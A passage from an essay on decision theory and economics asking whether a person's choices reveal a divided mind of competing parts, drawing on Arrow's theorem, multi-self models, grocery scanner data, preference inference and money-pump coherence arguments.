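The circle depends on convenience ranking the middle verdict, revision, last. If convenience ranked rejection first, revision second and acceptance last, revision would beat both of the other verdicts.

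### Arrow's theorem and a single person

Ana could give each verdict two points for every aim that ranks it first and one for every aim that ranks it second. All three verdicts would then tie on three points. But if convenience came to rank accepting above rejecting, acceptance would have four points and revision three. Acceptance would move ahead of revision even though none of her aims had changed its ranking of those two.

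The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem, first published in 1950, concerns rules that take any set of rankings of three or more options and produce one complete and transitive ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every part prefers one option to another, so does the whole.
- The whole's ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.
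- No single part always gets its way.

Majority voting fails to produce a transitive ranking, the points system breaks the second condition, and always doing what fairness favours breaks the third.

The theorem is less of a problem for one person than for a society, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. Ana may also know how much each aim matters to her on a given occasion. If she can put her aims on a common scale, she can score each option with a weighted sum, and preferences based on those scores can't form a cycle. Someone torn between her career and her loyalty to a friend may have no such scale, and then the theorem applies to her fully.

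A person can also choose in a circle without having several aims. Butler and Blavatskyy point out in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2019) that the voting paradox can arise when one person compares risky options. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. Of the nine possible combinations of prizes for each pair, A pays more than B in five, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose in a circle, though all she wants is the bigger prize. The circle would disappear if she went by the average prize, because every lottery averages 5. Butler and Blavatskyy conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. Even if they are wrong about that, choosing in a circle is poor evidence that someone has more than one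 part.

### Parts that differ in patience

A weighted sum prevents circular preferences but can still produce inconsistent choices over time. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who get the same enjoyment from everything but discount the future differently. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. They choose whichever option has the higher combined value to them. Jackson and Yariv intend their results to cover motives within one person too, so the two can also be the impatient and patient parts of one mind.

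The parts must choose between 10 units of pleasure and 15 units a day later. Each cell of the table lists the value of the 10 units first and the value of the 15 units second.

| When the 10 arrives | Impatient part | Patient part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 / 7.5 | 10 / 12 | **20** / 19.5 |
| Tomorrow | 5 / 3.75 | 8 / 9.6 | 13 / **13.35** |
| In five days | 0.31 / 0.23 | 3.28 / 3.93 | 3.59 / **4.17** |

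The impatient part always prefers the 10 and the patient part always prefers the 15, so neither changes its mind. Together they take the 10 if it is available today but prefer to wait for the 15 if both rewards are further off. This pattern, called present bias, arises because the impatient part cares very little about anything a few days away, which leaves the patient part to decide about the future almost alone.

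Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of parts with different discount factors has this bias. If many parts have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward after *t* days is its amount divided by (1 + *t*). This is the same hyperbola that describes the choices of Ainslie's pigeons, so a group of consistent parts could produce it too.

Their main theorem covers far more than weighted sums. Suppose that each part is consistent over time, that the parts differ in patience, and that some rule combines their utility functions into one for the whole. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and no part is a dictator, the whole must be time-inconsistent. They call the whole consistent if, when it prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow, it also prefers $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101 days.

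The two parts could try to avoid this by settling on a discount factor between their own, such as 0.7. But they would then reject a deal in which they gain 41 today, lose 130 tomorrow and gain 100 the day after, even if each would accept it alone, because its discounted value at 0.7 is −1.

- For the impatient part, the deal is worth 41 − 65 + 25 = 1.
- For the patient part, it is worth 41 − 104 + 64 = 1.
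- For a whole with a discount factor of 0.7, it is worth 41 − 91 + 49 = −1.

Both parts want the deal, but the agent as a whole turns it down. A similar deal exists for every discount factor except 0.5 and 0.8, and choosing either of those makes one part a dictator.

Voting does no better. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting leads to cycles unless the available plans are very restricted, as does any other voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator. Here is an example with three parts that differ only in patience.

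| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| B | 4 | 130 | 100 | 34 | 94 | 172 |
| C | 38 | 0 | 200 | 46 | 88 | 166 |

Plan A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The moderately patient part doesn't settle every vote, even though its patience lies between that of the other two. It likes A best and C least, but the other two parts both prefer C to A and outvote it.

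### Choosing for other people

Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one person's choices affected payments to several others, who had different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Just under a third acted as if maximising only the total. The rest also gave some weight to equality, and those who cared about it most were inconsistent in less regular ways.

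The experiment shows how people combine preferences when they can see them laid out. It is much weaker evidence about how people combine their own motives, especially ones they deny. The planners may have been inconsistent only because they were trying to be fair to people who wanted different things.

Jackson and Yariv suggest that ordinary present bias might come from a similar combination of motives within each person. They acknowledge that the evidence on individuals is mixed. Many people make time-consistent choices in simple laboratory tasks, but models with time inconsistency fit how people save and exercise. If everyone used fixed weights to combine motives that differ in patience, consistent individuals should be about as rare as consistent planners. Perhaps many people have no such parts, or a single part handles simple questions about money.

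### When the weights change with the calendar

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem depends on an assumption that Jackson and Yariv do not state openly. They separate three properties:

- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow.
- *Stationarity*: on any given day, delaying two options equally doesn't change which one is better.
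- *Time invariance*: the whole ranks "10 now or 15 a day later" in the same way whatever the date.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. If the parts differ in patience, the whole can't have stationary preferences unless one part alone determines them. Without stationarity, the whole can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent. But it can still keep its plans if its preferences change with the date.

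Suppose that on Monday the whole plans to pass up 10 on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday. If both parts still have equal weight on Tuesday, the totals are 20 for taking the 10 and 19.5 for waiting, so the whole breaks its plan and takes the 10. Millner and Heal prove that the whole will keep all its plans only if the parts' weights change each day in proportion to their discount factors. In this example, the impatient part's weight is multiplied by 0.5 overnight and the patient part's by 0.8. The totals on Tuesday are then 13 and 13.35, the same as on Monday, so the whole waits.

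When the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, the impatient part's weight falls from 50% on Monday to 38% on Tuesday and 9% by Saturday. The agent as a whole sticks to its earlier plan by gradually letting the patient part take over.

Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers on a wild life. A time-consistent planner leaves things as they are, since Ada has already had her pleasure. A time-invariant planner, who gives the sisters equal weight again, would want to give Ada some of Bertha's money. Millner and Heal think time invariance is therefore often a poor assumption about groups.

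Assuming that the parts have the same weights each day may be more reasonable for one mind. A dieter's appetite does not lose its influence on Tuesday because she gave in to it on Monday, and she has no obvious date from which to start counting. Still, the theorem alone doesn't imply that a divided person will break her plans, although she will if her parts start each day with the same weights as the day before.

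An undivided person can also produce every number in this example. Suppose someone promises her money, and she thinks it equally likely that his promises have a 50% or an 80% chance of surviving each day. To her, 10 today is worth 10 and 15 tomorrow is worth 9.75, so she takes the 10. But 10 tomorrow is worth 6.5 and 15 the day after is worth 6.675, so she would rather wait. These values are the two parts' totals divided by two. If the promise still stands the next day, her probability that he is the 80% type rises from 50% to 62%. The 15 is then worth about 10.27 to her, so she keeps her plan to wait.

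Her beliefs have shifted exactly as Millner and Heal's weights do. But if a new stranger made her an offer every morning, she would take the 10 every time while intending to be patient in the future. Jackson and Yariv mention in a note that uncertainty of this kind is mathematically equivalent to adding up several people's utilities. Present bias is therefore weak evidence of division, even when it has exactly the form their theorem predicts.

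### Parts that play against each other

All the rules so far apply some formula to the parts' preferences. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common assumption that a person's choices straightforwardly reflect her values. Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, describe his alternative, in which "subagents" each pursue one value and the person's choice is the outcome of a game between them. Her choice then depends on the rules of the game as well as on the parts' preferences.

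One of Kavka's examples is an internal prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one part of Ana wants success, another wants comfort, and the two compete over her evening. Each can insist on getting its way or compromise. In the table, the first number shows how well the evening suits ambition and the second how well it suits comfort.

| | Comfort gives ground | Comfort insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition gives ground | Two hours of work, then a film (3, 3) | Films all evening (1, 4) |
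| Ambition insists | Work all evening (4, 1) | Work and videos open side by side (2, 2) |

Each part does better by insisting, whatever the other does. So Ana spends the evening half working and half watching videos, though both parts would have preferred two hours of work and a film. Maximizing a weighted sum of their payoffs could not lead to this, because (3, 3) beats (2, 2) with any positive weights.

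Kavka's parts exist at the same time, unlike the successive selves in Gold's smoker example, so they are closer to a second agent.

Musialik and Musialik find one great advantage in this approach. A weighted sum requires a common scale, but in a game each part only has to rank the outcomes for itself. A 3 for ambition need not be worth as much as a 3 for comfort. The approach could therefore explain how a person chooses between values that she can't compare. They also think it is hard to base a theory of choice on payoffs that the theorist has made up. The example of Ana's evening has this problem, since slightly different numbers would make both parts yield.

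Moreh (1993) challenged Kavka's example in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, and Kavka defended it the same year in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*. Any such game is hard to apply to one person because each part needs its own move. Two prisoners can each decide whether to talk, but Ana has only one body, so something has to turn "insist" and "insist" into a particular way of spending the evening. Separate moves are fairly plausible if the parts compete for her attention, which can switch back and forth every few minutes. They are less plausible for a single act, such as writing a 4 on a form. The parts also meet every evening, and players who care enough about the future can learn to cooperate in a game that goes on indefinitely.

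### A part that controls the budget

A mind could avoid such dilemmas if one part had authority over the others, like Shefrin and Thaler's planner. According to Musialik and Musialik, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected that such a planner only moves the single utility function up a level. The model by Liu and colleagues, in which Ego divides a budget between impulsive Hot and sensible Cold, supports his objection.

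Suppose the budget is 100, a bar of chocolate costs 2, and a unit of anything else costs 1. Hot and Cold both benefit from everything in the basket, whoever bought it. If *x* is the number of chocolate bars and *y* the amount of other goods, their utilities are

*U*(Hot) = *x*^0.7 *y*^0.3 and *U*(Cold) = *x*^0.4 *y*^0.6

Ego weights the two utilities equally. Its best choice is to give Hot about 54, all of which goes on chocolate, and Cold about 46, all of which goes on other goods.

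| Who decides | Chocolate bars | Other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Hot alone | 35 | 30 |
| Cold alone | 20 | 60 |
| Ego, by dividing the budget | 27 | 46 |
| One shopper maximising the average of the two utilities | 27 | 46 |

The last two rows match because Ego can get any basket between Hot's favourite and Cold's by changing the split. A single shopper with Ego's utility function would never want a basket outside that range, since moving back towards it would raise both Hot's and Cold's utilities. Ego therefore gets exactly what that shopper would have bought. The same reasoning works at other prices and incomes, so the three parts together are as consistent as one ordinary shopper. The basket is the same if Cold shops before Hot.

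Even without an intelligent Ego, the division in this example would not show in the purchases. If each part received half the budget, Hot would spend its 50 on chocolate and Cold would spend its 50 on other goods, whatever chocolate cost. An undivided shopper who always spent half her money on chocolate would make the same purchases.

If the two parts shopped separately, an observer would see one basket with only chocolate and another with none, which would look odd, though an undivided person might also buy her chocolate on a separate trip. The combined purchases would look inconsistent if Ego's weights changed. Liu and colleagues cite Cherchye and colleagues (2020), who found that people's purchases of healthy food decline from January to December. Cherchye and colleagues attribute this to a shift in weight from a healthy self to an unhealthy one, but a single self whose New Year's resolution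 wears off would buy the same food.

### Inconsistencies that could point to division

A person can be divided and still choose consistently, as Hot, Cold and Ego do, so consistent behaviour is no evidence that someone has only one part. Choosing in circles and present bias are poor evidence that she has several, because a person with one aim can show both.

An outcome like Ana's wasted evening is better evidence. Someone who weighed ambition against comfort would not choose an evening that was worse for both, at least not repeatedly. Ana might still do so out of habit or inattention. One test is to point out how badly the evenings go. This should help if she hasn't noticed, but it should change little if two parts are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because each part still does better by insisting. A rule that restrained both parts at once, such as a timer that blocks videos until eight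 o'clock and work after it, would help more. But habits can also persist despite good advice and change with a timer, so this test would only make one explanation more likely.

It would also not be evidence of concealment, since Ana knows that she wants both success and comfort. Her envy might cause no inconsistency if it has the same weight in every review.

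## Whether choices can reveal how many parts there are

A diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and beef. On another night the menu also has fish, and she orders beef. No single ranking of the dishes can explain both choices, because a ranking that puts chicken above beef does so whether or not there is fish. Lotz and Gosselin mention this well-known anomaly when they argue for a rational unconscious, though they admit that their model doesn't solve it.

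Suppose a person chooses chicken over beef, but chooses beef when fish is also on the menu. Two parts can explain these choices. One part prefers chicken to beef and decides when there is no fish, while the other likes beef best and decides when there is fish.

A single agent who learns something from the menu can also reverse her choice when an option is added. Suppose chicken is worth 7 to her, well-cooked beef 10 and badly cooked beef 2. She thinks there is a 40% chance that an ordinary restaurant cooks beef well, which makes the beef worth 5.2, so she orders chicken. A restaurant that also serves fresh fish probably has a better cook. If seeing fish on the menu raises her estimate to 80%, the beef is worth 8.4 and she orders it. Her tastes are the same in both restaurants. The economist Amartya Sen called this kind of information the "epistemic value of the menu".

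### Enough rankings can explain any choices

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings it takes to explain a person's choices if each choice only has to be the best option according to one of them. One ranking is enough exactly when the option a person picks from a menu is still her pick after any of the other options are removed. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and the diner's choices violate it.

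"Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales" proves that *N* − 1 rankings can explain any choices among *N* options. Take an option, *b*, that the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, make a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second. If she chooses something other than *b*, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. If she chooses *b*, some option must be missing from the menu, and *b* is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing one first.

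For the diner, *b* can be chicken. One ranking is then beef, chicken, fish, and the other is the reverse. Together they explain her choices, but they would also explain any other choices she might have made from the shorter menus. There are 24 possible patterns of choice among three dishes. A single ranking can produce only six of them, but each of the 24 can be explained by some pair of rankings.

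Ana also has three options: accept, revise and reject. A theorist can therefore explain any set of verdicts by giving her two parts, if the theorist is free to say which part was in charge each time.

Kalai and colleagues proved that as the number of options, *N*, grows, the share of choice patterns that need all *N* − 1 rankings approaches 100%. They suggest judging an explanation by how few rankings it uses. If two rankings explained Ana's choices among twenty options, that would be an informative finding about her choices.

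The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices can differ from the number of motives she has. Someone at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may have one simple policy of getting plenty of cake without looking greedy, yet explaining her choices among eight slices takes three rankings. A voter who always picks the middle candidate may be balancing two opposed aims, but with 100 candidates, explaining his choices takes more than 40 rankings.

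The error can also go the other way. Suppose Ana picks the fairest verdict available if it is fair enough, and otherwise the one that suits her best. This description mentions two motives, but a single ranking produces the same choices. It lists the sufficiently fair verdicts first, in order of fairness, and then the rest in order of how well they suit her.

A small change to the policy makes a second ranking necessary. Suppose Ana picks the fairest verdict unless it is too painful, meaning that it scores below 1 for envy, in which case she picks the verdict that scores highest for envy. Accepting her rival's paper scores 3 for fairness and 0 for envy, asking for revisions scores 2 and 2, and rejecting it scores 0 and 3. When the form offers all three verdicts, acceptance is fairest but too painful, so she rejects the paper. When the form has no "accept" box, revision is the fairest verdict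 and isn't too painful, so she asks for revisions. She gives a kinder verdict because the form lacks an option she would not have chosen. But an undivided reviewer might do the same if she took the shorter form as a sign that the journal was looking at early drafts.

### Knowing how the parts combine

In the models so far, one part controls each choice. A theory that says exactly how all the parts combine looks easier to refute. The combining rule has to depend on which options are available, because parts combined in a weighted sum with fixed weights choose as one agent would. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz propose such a rule, in which a person's selves bargain over the available options. They use it to explain why people often favour a middle option.

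A simpler rule is to give each part more influence when it has more at stake. Suppose the diner has one part that cares about taste and another that cares about price. Each part's weight is the difference between how much it values its best and worst options on the menu. Adding fish, which is very expensive, raises the price part's weight from 2 to 6, while the taste part's weight stays at 3.

| Dish | Taste | Price | Total without fish | Total with fish |
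|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | **17** | 33 |
| Beef | 0 | 6 | 12 | **36** |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Nobody orders the fish, but its price makes the diner more careful about money, and she switches to beef.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, showed that without a limit on the number of parts, even a complete theory of how the parts' preferences combine typically has no testable implications. Whatever the person does, some collection of parts would have done it under that theory.

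Ambrus and Rozen measure how irrational a set of choices is by counting its violations of independence, such as the diner's switch to beef. The number of violations that a rule is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to the number of parts. Their 2008 working paper shows that, for rules unaffected by the scale of the utilities, five "reasons" per "mistake" are almost always enough. A diner who makes ten mistakes therefore needs no more than fifty parts. Five per mistake is an upper limit, and in the table two parts were enough for one mistake.

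Someone could explain any review Ana writes by adding another part to her mind. An envious part explains the low scores, a part that fears the editor explains her praise for one of the rival's papers, and a part that resents favours explains her harshness to a friend. With no limit on the number of parts, no review could count against the theory. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. An economist studying a household can count the people who live there, but nobody can count Ana's parts that way, so the number has to come from a theory or from other evidence about her mind.

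### Preferences and failures of rationality

The same problem arises with a single part. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They represent a person as a *reward function*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

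Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Ana may want to be fair but have a planner that distorts her reading of one person's papers. She may want to hold her rival back and be good at it. Or she may want to help him and be so bad at it that she always does the opposite. All three descriptions fit every review she has written and every review she will write, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

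The natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't help. Some of the simplest descriptions are useless, for example that Ana wants nothing and just happens to write these reviews, or that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does. And for any sensible description there is another of about the same length in which she wants the reverse and her planner reverses it back. (The argument about simplicity is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and an odd enough language could make any description short.)

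The choice of description matters to anyone who wants to help her. Whatever plan they choose, there is a possible reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall any plan could have.

Yet people often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption might be that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. This makes it unlikely that Ana is trying to help her rival, but it doesn't show whether she is a biased reviewer who wants to be fair or a competent one who wants to do harm. A theorist of the hidden agent needs a further assumption to favour the second description, and another to assign the harmful aim to a separate part of her.

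### Two selves in the supermarket

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2020), in *A new year, a new you?*, limited the number of selves to two and tested the model on real purchases. According to their 2019 draft, the data cover 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone. Each person used a scanner at home to record all the groceries they bought for at least two years between 2005 and 2011. The researchers sorted 113,025 products into 85 types of food and drink.

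People's diets varied about as much from month to month as they did from one person to another. For the typical person, the share of calories from healthy food was about 5 percentage points lower at the end of the year than at the beginning, which is about the same as the average difference between obese people and people of normal weight. But according to Cherchye and colleagues' 2017 draft, January was the healthiest month for only about a third of people.

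In the model, a healthy self cares only about healthy food and an unhealthy self cares only about unhealthy food. Each has stable preferences, and they split the monthly food budget. The share spent on healthy food shows how much bargaining power the healthy self has that month.

To test this, the researchers checked whether each self's purchases could come from one stable set of preferences. Suppose that in March a shopper could have afforded the fruit and vegetables she bought in April, but chose a different selection. If in April she could have bought the March selection for less than she spent, her healthy self's choices are inconsistent. Almost 20% of people passed the test for both selves, nearly twice the pass rate for a model of one self with stable preferences over all 85 types of food. For the rest, the two-self model needed only small adjustments, averaging about 1% of the budget.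 Randomly generated shopping baskets usually fitted much worse, so the model does rule out some behaviour.

Two features of the test favor the two-self model. The researchers treated 34 types of food as always healthy and 24 as always unhealthy, and divided the other 27 in whatever way made the model fit each person best. The model also allows bargaining power to change every month for any reason. If a shopper buys more biscuits in December, this can count against the one-self model, but under the two-self model it can be explained by her unhealthy self having more power that month. Liu and colleagues object that these changes in power are arbitrary.

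Prices, budgets, advertising and weather explained only about a fifth of the changes in each person's diet, or about a quarter in the 2019 draft. The unexplained changes were larger for younger people, people with lower incomes and people who said they spent money without thinking. This suggests that the changes are related to impulsiveness, but a person can be impulsive without having two selves.

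A single person whose taste for biscuits rises and falls would fit the data equally well. Cherchye and colleagues accept that other models might explain the purchases, and they note in their 2017 draft that many models with several selves predict the same choices. The results are good evidence against one set of unchanging preferences over food, at least for many of these people, but we can infer very little from them about how many selves each person has.

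The 2017 draft also points out that someone who always eats badly might have a permanent problem with self-control or might just like unhealthy food, and that the model can't distinguish between the two. The same problem arises if Ana marks her rival down by three points every time. The three-point gap, like the gap in Lotz's equation, shows how strong the influence is but not where it comes from.

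### Making a hidden part testable

A theory that Ana has two parts is testable only if some possible choices would contradict it. Limiting the theory to two parts isn't enough if there are only three verdicts, because two rankings can then explain any choices she makes. With four verdicts, two rankings can't explain some patterns of choice. Suppose the journal's review form lists accept, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, but sometimes leaves one out. Ana reviews several of her rival's papers, all of similar quality.

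| Missing from the form | Ana's verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Major revisions |
| Reject | Minor revisions |
| Accept | Reject |
| Minor revisions | Accept |

One part must like major revisions best, since she chooses them from the full form. At least two of the shorter forms include the other part's favorite, whatever it is, and on those forms she should choose either that favorite or major revisions. But she never chooses major revisions on the three shorter forms, and she makes a different choice on each, so no two rankings can explain her choices. Models that blend the parts' preferences also need limits on how freely the weights can change.

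Before seeing the reviews, the theorist should also say what the hidden part wants. Suppose the theorist says it wants to damage the rival's reputation, and the rival then submits a correction admitting a serious error in his most famous paper. A part with that aim should want the correction published, so Ana should score it higher than a stranger's. If she simply reacts badly to his name, she should score it lower, as she does his other papers. The prediction also assumes that the part is reasonably competent. Otherwise, a low score could be a failed attempt to hurt him, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns.

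A high score for the correction would support the stated aim, but a single agent with an unacknowledged wish to see her rival fail would also give one. To tell these motives apart, researchers need to measure what Ana knows separately from how she scores. In the diner's case, someone could offer her a bet, before she orders, on whether the restaurant cooks beef well. If seeing fish on the menu makes her more willing to bet on the beef, she has learned something from the menu, and a second part is unnecessary. If it changes her order but not her bet, the learning explanation looks much weaker.

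The journal could again hide authors' names and pay Ana for guessing which papers are her rival's. It should do this before anyone fits a model to her scores, so that nobody can adjust what the hidden part supposedly knows to suit the results. If she can identify his papers, one agent with a secret grudge is enough to explain her scores. If she can't, a hidden part with the stated aim should still mark down his ordinary papers and favour his correction, whereas an unconscious reaction to his style should lower her scores for both.

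### Judging welfare when the parts are unknown

Sometimes we need to judge how a change will affect someone before we have identified the parts, such as whether a diner will be worse off if the restaurant stops serving chicken. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, treat a person's choices as a compromise between conflicting preferences that she holds at the same time. Many different sets of preferences could explain the same choices, so they find all of these sets and calculate the largest and smallest change in welfare that any of them allows.

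Suppose the diner's parts cast weighted votes, and the dish with the most weight wins. When the menu has only chicken and beef, chicken wins, so parts with more than half the total weight prefer chicken to beef. When fish is added, beef wins, so it must be the favourite of parts with more than a third of the weight. Those parts prefer beef to chicken, so the parts that prefer chicken to beef must have less than two thirds of the weight.

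So parts that together hold between half and two thirds of the weight would be better off if the waiter brought her chicken instead of the beef she ordered. This holds whether she has three parts or three hundred. Beef wins the three-way vote only because some of the parts that prefer chicken to beef like fish best.

These limits depend on the voting rule and on the assumption that the diner really has conflicting preferences. If she ordered beef because she learned something about the cook from the fish, swapping it for chicken would make her worse off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2007) judge welfare from choices alone, without relying on a particular model of the mind. This is safer, but it can't always determine which option is better for her. The diner has chosen both chicken and beef, each when the other was available, so her choices don't settle the question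 without a further assumption.

Green and Hojman's method would count Ana's envy as one of the preferences that make up her welfare. If envy had enough weight, she could count as better off under this method for having given her rival a 4. No number of observed choices will settle whether a motive she disowns should count at all, which is the question Dai raised about the unconscious part.

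## Whether coherence arguments apply to a divided agent

A person's choices can leave her worse off, though they can't settle how many parts she has. A *coherence argument* starts from such losses and holds that an agent whose preferences lack a certain form, usually that of a single utility function, will follow a plan that is worse by its own standards. If that is right, a mind with competing parts is worse off for being divided, and the parts have a reason to merge. Anyone who believes in a lasting second agent would then have to explain why the parts never merged.

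### Paying to go round in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three jobs. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason.

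The agent starts with the contract for the full professorship. She bribes the dean with $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

If she knew his plan, she would foresee that taking the associate post leads to paying for the full professorship, so she would stop after the first swap and keep the assistant post. But Gustafsson describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to leave her with the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for nothing. If she refuses that too, she can choose between the assistant post and the full professorship.

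At the last step she would take the assistant post. If she refuses the associate post, she will therefore end up with the assistant post, which she likes less, so she would accept the associate post. This means that if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with the associate post, and she prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20. So she pays $20 to keep a contract she could have kept by refusing every offer.

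Ana's majority vote among fairness, envy and convenience also produced circular preferences. A journal that charged reviewers a small fee to change a verdict could collect from her indefinitely, and the loss would set back all three aims if money could help advance each of them. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, treats the lost money as a symptom of a problem that exists even if nobody exploits her. Someone with circular preferences can't make a satisfying choice, because she always prefers one of the alternatives.

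### An egg, an album and no ranking

Two parts with equal power are more likely to leave options unranked than to rank them in a circle. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg.

Suppose she has the egg. A dealer offers her the album for it, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers to return the egg for the album and $100. She doesn't rank the album against the egg minus $100 either, so she may accept again. She now has the egg and $100 less, although she could have kept the egg for nothing.

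Her preferences allow this loss but don't make it inevitable, since she could just as well have kept the album. She could also have cautiously refused the first swap, because it might leave her with something worse than the egg and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works on cautious people. Here is how it works with the egg and the album.

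| Step | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, minus $100 | Step 2 |
| 2 | Egg, minus $200 | Step 3 |
| 3 | Album | Step 4 |
| 4 | Album, minus $100 | Egg |

She could choose either way at step 4. Refusing the album at step 3 therefore risks getting the album minus $100 and can't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would take the album. At step 2 she faces the egg minus $200 or the album, which are unranked, so she could choose either. Refusing at step 1 therefore risks costing her $200 instead of $100, and the only other possible outcome is the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg minus $100. So she pays $100 at step 1.

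The debate about divided agents depends on the money pump for completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single expected utility function can represent an agent's preferences exactly when they meet four conditions, one of which is completeness. Thornley points out that the theorem isn't about losing money, so a coherence argument has to add a money pump for each condition. Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three conditions.

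### A committee in which every part has a veto

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a divided agent can have incomplete preferences and still be impossible to exploit. He imagines a two-member committee that orders pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee switches pizzas only if neither member ends up worse off.

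| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will trade plain cheese for any other option, and either single topping for both. It never trades pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse. Nobody can make it pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, because at some point a member would have to approve a loss.

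The committee's final choice of pizza depends on the order of the offers. It accepts whichever of pepperoni and mushroom a waiter offers first, then refuses the other. An observer who saw only the final pizza might think the committee's tastes had changed.

Wentworth thinks such path dependence usually comes from something the observer can't see. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, but Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. Her preferences are consistent if "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" count as different situations. She can't move directly from one to the other, so she never has to rank them. In a financial market, the hidden fact is how wealth is distributed among the traders. Outsiders find it hard to exploit a market, yet in general no single utility function describes a market's behavior.

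Ana's fair and envious parts rank the verdicts in opposite orders, so, like this committee, they would keep whichever verdict was already ticked on the journal's form.

Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. He took this as theoretical support for the idea that people consist of many negotiating subagents. The support is weak because, as in the supermarket example, the same behavior can fit either one self or several. A committee with one member for each career can represent someone who can't choose between law and music, even if she has only one self and is undecided. A reader of the post also doubted that human parts need unanimous consent, since people with akrasia seem to have groups of subagents pulling against each other. Another replied that a mind may look unanimous if one counts only the parts strong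 enough to block a given decision.

### Why the parts might sign a contract

Four years later Wentworth retracted the argument. Fellow researcher Nate Soares had persuaded him that a committee with vetoes wastes opportunities, and that its members could do better by making a deal in advance. Wentworth and David Lorell explain the objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using themselves as an example of such a committee.

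| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they can't rank it against the other two. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

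Suppose they have a 50% chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 50% chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. They can decide in advance which swaps to allow.

| Swaps allowed | What they eat | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only mushroom to anchovy | Always anchovy | 3 | 1 |
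| Only anchovy to pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If each gives up his veto, both gain half a point on average. They eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni takes the place of mushroom.

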